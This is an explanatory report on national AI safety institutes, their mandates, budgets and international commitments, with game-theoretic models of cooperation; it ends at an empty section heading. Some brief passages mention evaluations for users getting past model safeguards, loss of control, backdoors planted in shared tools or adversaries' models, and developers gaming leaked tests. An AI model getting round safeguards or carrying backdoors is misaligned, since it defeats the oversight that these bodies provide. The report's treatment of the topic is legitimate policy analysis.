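# How national AI safety bodies balance domestic interests against international governance commitments

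## National AI safety bodies and the kinds of international commitment

A national AI safety body is a government office that tests advanced AI models or coordinates a country's work on AI safety. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about ten governments, counting the European Union, now have one. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American body was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since October 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls the American body CAISI throughout.

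The governments that fund national AI safety bodies have also made promises to one another about AI safety. One country's taxpayers therefore fund a body that also has work to do for other countries, and that work may disadvantage the country paying for it. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave AISI the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It also undertook to share AISI's test results with other countries where the models would be used, as far as AISI could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

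Suppose AISI finds that a new model can break into software used by both British hospitals and foreign ministries. Telling every partner at once would keep its promise, but waiting until the British hospitals have patched their systems would protect the taxpayers who funded the test, while leaving everyone else exposed in the meantime. A somewhat similar case arose in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The aim, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to secure American systems first.

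### What the bodies do

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese bodies and found that they have much the same design: each is a technical office inside government that works only on the safety of advanced AI and has no regulatory powers. The paper divides their work into research, standards and cooperation, and describes testing as central to all three.

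Evaluation means setting a model tasks and recording what it can do and what it will do. AISI's early evaluations tested whether a model could help with a cyberattack, provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out chains of actions that people might struggle to control. They also tested whether a user could get past its safeguards through prompting. Pre-deployment testing by an outside body gives the developer a chance to change the model before release. The British government argued that the state should do this work because tests bearing on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

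Most research aims to improve testing, and AISI has published its own testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Work on standards ranges from writing draft guidance for companies to taking part in formal international committees. Cooperation with other governments includes exchanging methods, running joint tests and hosting meetings. AISI also supplies part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Few bodies do all of this. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development and planned to use tests built by partner institutes. A body that relies on its partners' tests can hardly do its domestic work without international cooperation.

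CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. CAISI has the smaller budget even though most of the leading AI developers are in the US.

Almost none of these offices can compel a company to act. The British government wrote in 2023 that AISI was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's role as making voluntary agreements with developers and helping with voluntary standards. CAISI depends on such agreements for access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, and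 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were added in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Araujo and colleagues argue that staying out of regulation spared the bodies political fights and paperwork, and that small expert offices could keep pace with the technology. They also think government status gives the bodies some leverage, because a company that refuses a voluntary test may expect stricter rules later. This seems plausible when the company and the government are in the same country, but less so across a border, which is AISI's usual situation because most of the developers it wants to test are American.

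The exception is the European Union's AI Office, which represents the EU among the safety bodies and also enforces the AI Act. The think tank CFG, in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, called it the only one of these institutions set up with regulatory powers. The office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Elsewhere, little had changed by February 2026, when the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

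### The ladder of commitments

A state can make a soft commitment, which is a public promise without legal force, or a binding commitment, which is a legal duty it accepts, usually by ratifying a treaty. Several kinds of commitment fall between a speech and a treaty, and they differ in whom they bind and in what happens to a party that breaks them.

**Summit declaration.** In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that people should design and use AI "in a manner that is safe". This is a political commitment by governments and places no obligations on companies or safety bodies. No court hears complaints about breaches, and other signatories can do little more than criticise. The wording is so general that it may be hard to establish that a government has broken the commitment.

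**Statement between institutes.** At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety bodies. The bodies met in San Francisco that November and adopted a joint mission statement. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). The safety bodies themselves promise staff time and information, within the limits their ministers set. CFG observed that each member could decide what the Seoul aim of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI required of its institute. A member that stops contributing risks losing some goodwill and perhaps its share of the joint work.

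British and American ministers signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, under which their AI safety institutes would develop tests together and run at least one joint exercise. Britain uses this form only for arrangements without legal force, so the memorandum binds the two governments politically. Unlike participants in a summit, however, each government knows exactly who has defaulted and can respond by withholding something the other wants. In August 2024, NIST announced that the American institute planned to collaborate closely with the British one in giving Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on their models.

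Engineers and officials write **technical standards** in committees such as SC 42, the joint AI committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC. The OECD lists AISI among the contributors to the committee's work. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It places no obligations on states, but a company that adopts it can ask an auditor for a certificate, which it can lose if it falls short. Standards become more binding when a law or contract refers to them, and world trade rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that sends nobody to the committee may therefore have to base its rules on standards it didn't help write.

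The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. Once in force, it binds the states that have ratified it. Under the general law of treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify a breach, and a state in breach must stop and repair the harm. But the convention has no court of its own, and it relies on reports to a conference of the parties and on negotiation when parties disagree. It also excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security, the areas where governments feel their own interests most strongly.

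A commitment's legal force is therefore a poor guide to its practical effect. An unenforceable memorandum may lead to more models being tested than a treaty will. Non-binding commitments also share a weakness that comes from how the safety bodies are designed. A body with no power to make a company hand over a model needs the company's cooperation to keep any promise that depends on having it.

### The body and its government

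A safety body tests and advises, while ministers sign or refuse agreements and legislate. In late November 2026, for example, AISI's two directors sent the British prime minister the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Only the prime minister could decide to take this warning to other governments. The next day, Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and announced a plan to seek an agreement on AI among the G20, the group of major economies, when Britain holds its presidency in 2027.

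In Washington, the line between the two has become harder to draw. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to transfer three senior officials there, which a White House official attributed to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared political pressure on the findings, while others thought the move might bring CAISI more attention and money. The Associated Press also reported that CAISI was no longer publishing its research. That seems too broad, since NIST lists guidance issued under the body's newest name, but Congress asked in August why public reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped.

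Elections also affect safety bodies' agreements with companies. CAISI, the US safety body, renegotiated its 2024 terms with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The September 2026 request to keep models from the UK's AISI came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), not from CAISI.

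A government decides its AI safety body's budget, leadership, name and reporting line, so much of what people describe as the body's choice is the government's. The staff still shape the tests and the wording of warnings, and a body's good reputation is partly due to their work. Some developers told CFG that they had chosen to work with AISI because it did the best work.

### Three relations between interest and commitment

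A domestic interest is whatever the government of the day believes will benefit its own country, such as security, growth or influence. That government can be wrong, and its successor may disagree.

Two older sets of rules also bear on AI. Labour standards are minimum rules on pay, safety, hours, organising and forced labour, chiefly those of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. They are relevant to data workers, who label data, rate model answers or screen harmful content for AI systems, often in a poorer country than the developer's. Humanitarian standards protect people in war and crisis. Their core is international humanitarian law, including the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified.

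A country's domestic interests and international commitments may coincide. In its 2023 paper on AISI, the UK government promised to share the institute's work with the world. It also promised to make the UK "a global hub for safety research" and to deepen the country's stake in a strategically important technology. Britain gave up nothing by keeping both promises. Such cases are common, but they are weak evidence of what a government would do if a commitment conflicted with its interests.

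Domestic interests can conflict with international commitments, as US dealings with the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) show. When AISI was launched, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the two countries' institutes would work "in lockstep". In September 2026 a senior US official defended a request to withhold models from AISI, saying "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The relation between a country's interests and its commitments can therefore change twice in three years, because a new government takes office or the existing one changes its policy.

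An international AI commitment may also not address an issue at all. The UK government gave AISI four early testing priorities: dangerous capabilities, effects on society, system security and loss of control. None of these covers the conditions of data workers, and the Bletchley Declaration has no clause on their pay. Where there is such a gap, a safety body can follow its domestic mandate without breaking any AI commitment, but the state is still bound by any labour and humanitarian treaties it has ratified. Those treaties were written without AI safety bodies in mind, but they have legal force, which most of the AI commitments about those bodies' work lack.

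### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments adopt the Bletchley Declaration; the UK and US announce their institutes |
| February 2024 | Japan establishes its institute |
| April 2024 | The UK and US sign a memorandum on testing |
| May 2024 | Governments agree in Seoul to link their institutes; the EU's AI Office begins work |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the US institute |
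| September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature |
| November 2024 | The Network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco |
| February 2025 | The UK and US decline to sign the Paris summit statement; AISI takes its present name |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| December 2025 | The Network takes its present name |
| February 2026 | The second *International AI Safety Report* appears; India hosts the AI Impact Summit |
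| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI |
| September 2026 | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI |
| October 2026 | The Telegraph reports that the US has reversed the request; CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham announces the plan for a G20 agreement on AI |
| December 2026 | Britain's G20 presidency, and any agreement under it, still lie ahead |

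## When it pays a government to cooperate on AI safety

Few of the promises governments have made to each other about AI safety carry a penalty for breaking them. A government that keeps such a promise probably does so because it benefits, or because it expects its partners to retaliate if it stops. Political scientists have long used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when governments will cooperate in this way on trade, arms control and pollution. The same reasoning can be applied to AI testing, though with invented numbers.

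### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two governments have agreed on a shared standard for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each must now decide whether to keep the standard or drop it, without knowing what the other will do. If both keep it, each can rely on the other's test results, which is worth 4 to each. If both drop it, each tests alone, which is worth 2 to each. If only one drops it, that government gets 3, perhaps because developers move some work to the country with lighter tests, and the other gets 0.

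| | Second government keeps | Second government drops |
|---|---|---|
| **First government keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First government drops** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is the first government's payoff. If that government were sure its partner would keep the standard, it would keep it too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If it were sure its partner would drop the standard, it would also drop it, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. In practice it can't be sure. If the partner keeps the standard with probability p, the government's average payoff is 4p from keeping it and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from dropping it. Keeping the standard is at least as good as dropping it only if 4p ≥ p + 2, so p must be at least 2/3.

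A government that thinks its partner is 60% likely to keep the standard should therefore drop it, even though it would prefer that both kept it. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side lacks assurance about the other. Once both have it, neither needs to threaten the other. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) lists rules for bank transfers between countries and for notification after nuclear accidents as typical agreements that no party gains by leaving on its own.

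Now suppose that dropping the standard alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because a developer can release a valuable model months before its foreign competitors. Each government then does better by dropping the standard, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the partner keeps the standard, and 2 rather than 0 if the partner drops it. Both governments therefore drop it and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round, assurance that the partner will keep the standard doesn't solve it.

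Governments rarely deal with each other only once, though. New models keep coming out, and the same partners face the same choice each time. Suppose each government follows the grim trigger strategy, in which it keeps the standard until the other side drops it, then drops it forever. Whether this works depends on how much the governments care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one point in the next round, so if δ is 0.9, that point is worth nine-tenths of a point now.

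Keeping the standard forever is worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ). Dropping it now brings 5 in this round and 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the standard is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ. Cooperation can therefore last if δ is at least 1/3.

This condition assumes that each government sees at once what the other has done. If the partner needs one extra round to notice, the government that stops cooperating gets 5 twice before its payoff falls to 2, and the threshold for δ rises to about 0.58. A government may find it hard to tell from outside whether a foreign safety body still runs the agreed tests properly. A minister who expects to lose office within the year may also have a low δ, whatever the country's long-term interest.

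Another drawback of the grim trigger is that a single misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. Downs warns that when parties cannot observe each other well, they can mistake compliance for a violation and set off a spiral of retaliation. He suggests requiring more evidence before punishing, but making the punishment heavier. In the example, a milder response, in which the partner drops the standard for only one round, also sustains cooperation as long as δ is at least 1/2.

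### The minister's two tables

In the example, each government is a single player with one set of preferences. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, gave a more realistic account, in which a national leader negotiates at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and the other with domestic political parties, agencies and interest groups. Putnam called the set of agreements that would get enough support at home the negotiator's "win-set". An international agreement is possible only where the win-sets of all the negotiators overlap.

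Suppose an AI minister is negotiating a deal under which safety bodies share all their test results within a week. Foreign partners want the results quickly and in full. At home, the security agencies would accept the deal if it left out findings about cyberattacks, the developers if it protected their trade secrets, and the finance ministry if it didn't drive investment abroad. The minister can sign only a deal that meets all three domestic conditions, and the foreign partners may no longer want that deal.

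Putnam counts as ratification any domestic process, formal or informal, that a government needs to go through to carry out an agreement, not just a vote in parliament. If labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has in effect failed. AI developers are in a similar position, because a developer that refuses to hand over a model can block a joint test that two governments have agreed on.

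The payoff table misses Putnam's distinction between voluntary defection, where a government breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so, and involuntary defection, where it cannot get the promise carried out at home. Threats of punishment may deter a government tempted to cheat, but they have much less effect on a minister who can't get developers to cooperate. That minister would do better to promise less, or to get the developers' agreement before signing. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two kinds of defection apart, and Putnam notes that a negotiator may present a voluntary defection as involuntary. When the White House asked developers in 2026 to withhold models from AISI, it was open about the choice being its own.

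A small win-set can also be an advantage. During talks on the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to be acceptable to 67 senators. An AI minister can likewise tell foreign partners that the security agencies will never accept full disclosure, and may get better terms as a result. If both sides do this, there may be no deal that both can accept.

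Putnam expects a country to have a smaller win-set, the range of agreements it could ratify at home, when failing to agree would do it little harm. Self-sufficient countries should therefore sign fewer agreements and bargain harder over them. By this reasoning, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, should be a more difficult partner in AI testing than Japan, whose institute planned to rely on tests built by others. But American agencies may also gain from British expertise, and the theory doesn't measure how much.

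Domestic disagreement sometimes helps international cooperation. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, and the United States agreed to end price controls on domestic oil. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy other countries were demanding, and used the foreign pressure to get it. An AI minister who favours compulsory testing but keeps losing the argument in cabinet might welcome similar pressure. However, Bonn is a single case that Putnam chose because it illustrates his theory well, and he describes the theory's two negotiating tables, one domestic and one international, as a metaphor that still needs formal analysis.

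### Promises that cost little

Bonn was unusual because the governments apparently did things they would not otherwise have done, at least not on that scale or so soon. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that most treaties require much less. They were responding to scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states generally comply with their treaties even though enforcement is rare. The managerial school attributed most lapses to vague wording, lack of administrative capacity or changed circumstances, and concluded that better management would do more for cooperation than punishment.

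Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but disputed the conclusion. They argued that governments may comply with their treaties because they chose treaties that were easy to comply with. To illustrate, they imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She finds that they make no more mistakes in concerts than orchestras in a district without cuts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that her district's orchestras switched to easier pieces.

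On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more profitable, so it needs a stronger punishment to deter cheating. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. With a δ of 0.95, two rounds of punishment are enough to protect a 5% cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. The same pattern appears in the testing example. If dropping the standard alone were worth 7, with the other payoffs unchanged, the grim trigger would need a δ of at least 3/5, and a single round of punishment would never be enough.

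The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators more automatic. An agreement's depth is hard to measure because it depends on what states would have done without a treaty, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at signing, or the trend before it, and admit that both are crude.

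The argument seriously weakens any assessment of AI commitments based on compliance alone. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same month that they adopted the Bletchley Declaration, so the institutes are weak evidence that the declaration changed anything. A high score for keeping summit promises would raise the same doubt.

Some scholars reply that agreements should start out soft, include nearly everyone and avoid coercion. They expect governments that keep meeting and exchanging information to come to trust each other, and their preferences to shift towards deeper cooperation. Downs describes this view in his 1998 article and then criticises it. The AI summits fit this design fairly well.

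The strength of the reply depends on which game the governments are playing. It is very strong in the assurance game. If a year of prompt, honest exchanges raises p from 0.6 to 0.7, keeping the standard becomes the better choice without any change in the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone doesn't remove the temptation to drop the standard. Information still helps, because the required δ falls from about 0.58 to 1/3 if a partner notices a dropped standard at once instead of a round late.

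Downs tested the reply on 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law, while 35 had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. The correlation between the strength of enforcement and the change in behaviour since signing was 0.74. He also compared 14 agreements that followed the soft, inclusive model with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. Nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The stricter ones had typically achieved more, and their membership had grown by an average of 308%.

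These numbers are small, and governments had chosen which agreements to enforce, so the correlation cannot show that enforcement caused the deeper cooperation. About two-thirds of the soft agreements did achieve something. Downs also expects young institutions to begin with statements of principle, because mistrust and uncertainty are greatest at the start. Both sides of the debate would therefore have predicted three years of mostly shallow AI promises, so those promises do little to settle it.

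If deeper AI agreements need enforcement, the penalty has to outweigh what a country gains by defecting alone, which in the prisoner's dilemma above means a penalty of more than 1 point. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes allowing only countries with a certified system of frontier AI regulation to import the most advanced chips. But this scheme builds on existing chip export controls, so it would be much easier to use against countries that import chips than against the United States. It also assumes that frontier AI will keep requiring huge amounts of computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker otherwise.

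### What rivals can share

Governments can build trust through exchange only if each has something it can safely share. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this case in examining which AI safety research might be shared in a similar way.

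"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" considers four dangers. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. The paper judges four areas of research against these dangers and finds verification and shared protocols easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations.

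Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Rivals can often limit the check to a fact that both sides have agreed to reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, did this by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Verification still carries risks, because an inspector in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a backdoor in a jointly built tool could let one side fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

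Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what all the parties already know, so they reveal little, although governments use standards committees to favour their own industries. Infrastructure is harder to share because computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous systems. Testing software such as AISI's Inspect is an exception, since sharing it reveals little about any country's secrets.

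Evaluations are the most awkward case for national AI safety bodies, because testing is central to their work. A good test of a dangerous capability is designed to draw out the model's best performance, and the techniques used may also make the model more useful. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A precise test of a dangerous skill can also serve as a target for someone building a model to have that skill. Assessing the threat to a country's own networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks, and joint tests may give a partner privileged access to the model.

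Test results can also be sensitive, as with the flaw in software that British hospitals and foreign ministries both use. A partner could use a report of such a flaw to defend itself or to attack someone else. That risk is a strong reason to delay disclosure or limit its detail, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, is more optimistic. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information, and it lists some risk evaluations among the areas where rivals have a common interest. It also recommends keeping evaluation materials secure so that developers cannot game the tests. The two positions are compatible if governments share their thresholds for action and the general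 results but keep the test questions and the techniques for drawing out capabilities private. A partner would then have to take the results partly on trust, so better verification would help.

Bucknall and colleagues judged risks but did not try to measure how often joint research has leaked secrets or to weigh the risks against the benefits. The areas they judged easier for cooperation also leave out much of what a safety body would most like to know about a foreign model. But some evaluations are less sensitive than others. Tests for false or biased answers reveal few national secrets, and tests in many languages need expertise that no single country has.

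### Where the payoffs come from

In the worked example, changing one payoff from 3 to 5 turned a problem of trust into a problem of temptation. Downs and colleagues concede that real governments' payoffs are notoriously hard to observe. An analyst cannot safely infer them from behaviour either, because a government that drops a standard may have doubted its partner or may have wanted an advantage. The first motive would call for reassurance and the second for penalties. The payoffs also cover only what governments want, not what they owe to people abroad.

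The calculation is even less reliable with more governments. The example has two players, while the Network has about ten members. Downs notes that as a group grows, each state has less incentive to punish a violator. Every member may hope that another will take on that burden.

A government's payoffs also depend on whose interests are counted. Putnam objected to treating the state as a single agent, and suggested that the word "state" should take a plural verb, because senior officials disagree about the national interest on nearly every important issue. Suppose that 45% of those whose support a minister needs would accept sharing test results but not methods, another 45% would accept sharing methods but not results, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Each deal could win 55% support over no agreement, so a foreign partner could get either one depending on which the minister negotiated,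 and no single set of payoffs for the government would predict the result.

Public statements don't help much in estimating the numbers either. Before the Bonn summit, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, presented himself as reluctant to accept the stimulus that other countries were demanding. According to Putnam, only Schmidt's closest advisers suspected that he wanted it.

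## What the founding mandates tell each body to put first

Speeches about AI safety may conceal what a government wants, as Helmut Schmidt's public reluctance before the 1978 Bonn summit apparently did. A safety body's mandate, the official text that sets its tasks, is somewhat better evidence of its priorities, because managers plan hiring and budget requests around it. In the US and UK, though, the mandate is mostly a minister's announcement, which the next minister can replace.

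The table compares the American, British and European bodies. It shows the American one twice, before and after its change in June 2025.

| | US AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | CAISI, since June 2025 | AISI, since February 2025 | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Host** | NIST, in the Commerce Department | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Cabinet Office since July 2026; science and technology department before | European Commission |
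| **Legal power** | None; voluntary agreements | None; voluntary agreements | None; voluntary agreements | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| **Budget** | $10 million a year | $10 million in fiscal 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | About eight times CAISI's | Part of the Commission's budget |
| **Staff** | Part of NIST's AI staff | Part of NIST's 93 AI posts; 34 more requested | Over 100 technical staff | More than 125 |
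| **Domestic purpose** | Advance the science of AI safety, as a basis for innovation | Test for security risks and support American developers | Protect national security and public safety | Run a single market that protects health, safety and basic rights |
| **International duty** | Help launch the Network and coordinate with allies | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of standards | Share findings with allies | Promote the EU's approach and cooperate with similar bodies |
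| **Labour standards** | No mention | No mention | No mention | Working conditions inside the EU, through its Charter of Fundamental Rights |
| **Humanitarian standards** | A general reference to human rights | No mention | No mention | Basic rights, but the Act excludes military AI |

### The American mandate

Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, published a strategic vision for the American institute in May 2024. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* gives its two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. The institute was to advance that science, spread good practice and support the organisations working on it. It planned to test advanced models and write guidelines with companies, civil society groups and foreign partners. The vision listed poor coordination between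 countries as one of the problems to solve. The same day, Raimondo announced that the institute would help launch what became the Network.

The United States had its own interest in this cooperation. Raimondo wanted the rules for AI written by "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", a group that presumably excluded China.

Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary under President Trump, replaced this programme in June 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI. It set six tasks:

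- Write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
- Compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the international competition.
- Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
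- Develop and run tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.
- Represent US interests abroad, by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring "US dominance of international AI standards".

Lutnick kept testing and voluntary agreements, dropped the role for civil society and the aim of better coordination between countries, and made foreign competition a subject of research. But he did not tell CAISI to leave the Network. A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported on a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the name and largely the same responsibilities, including international work.

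The statement does not define "burdensome," so it is unclear how far the last task conflicts with cooperation. A foreign law forcing American companies to hand over models for testing might well count. CAISI would then have to oppose a law that gave its partners the same access that CAISI gets by agreement. But a joint test that two governments accept saves a developer from going through two separate tests, so CAISI could defend it to its own minister as protection against burdensome regulation.

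"Dominance" is an odd aim in international standards committees, which work by consensus and national votes. In practice, the United States can try to be the first to submit a good draft. In a March presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described a pilot project that prepares early drafts of AI standards, takes public comments and then submits the drafts to standards organisations. The first two outlines cover testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. Other countries could benefit from a well-prepared draft, although an American draft will probably suit American companies best.

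The same presentation listed five areas of focus for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. All five are about American interests, though more secure American models would also benefit their foreign users. NIST also listed work it had taken on under the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, such as removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

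CAISI's funding has changed less than its mandate. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That money came out of the $55 million NIST had for AI research and measurement, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding.

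The administration then requested $27 million for CAISI in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, $16 million more than its existing base of $11 million. Two months after the House members' letter, Gates and Szakal (2026) gave the total as $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*. The same budget would cut NIST as a whole by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Two-thirds of that cut would come from ending one-off projects that Congress had added, but quantum science and biotechnology would also each lose about a third of their funding. AI was the only programme for which the submission proposed an increase, which is stronger evidence of priority than anything in Lutnick's statement.

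NIST gave commercial as well as protective reasons for the increase. It wanted to speed up the global adoption of American AI and "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". About $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and the other $5 million for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve in 2029 instead of five. Foreign governments could also read these reports and might learn more about frontier models from them, even though NIST justified the programme by competition with other countries.

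CAISI also has a weak legal footing. FedScoop noted that Congress had never formally authorised it, which helps explain how Lutnick could change its purpose with a press release. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish it by law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, the centre would assess security risks while supporting American leadership, and its work with industry would stay voluntary. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0. The bill would provide $20 million a year, but FedScoop reported that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, put the need closer to $100 million at a House hearing in July 2026. The witness at that hearing, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI would benefit from more money.

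In June 2026 the president gave some of the most sensitive testing to the National Security Agency. Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the agency's director decides which models have cyber capabilities serious enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing, doesn't mention CAISI, and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. It doesn't contradict CAISI's mandate, because Lutnick had given CAISI the lead only on unclassified tests, but it shows how limited that lead was.

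The latest renaming changed much less. Federal agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" under the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US medical research agency, applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. CAISI became CAISSI, and NIST lists almost the same six tasks for it, with "SI" in place of "AI".

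### The British mandate

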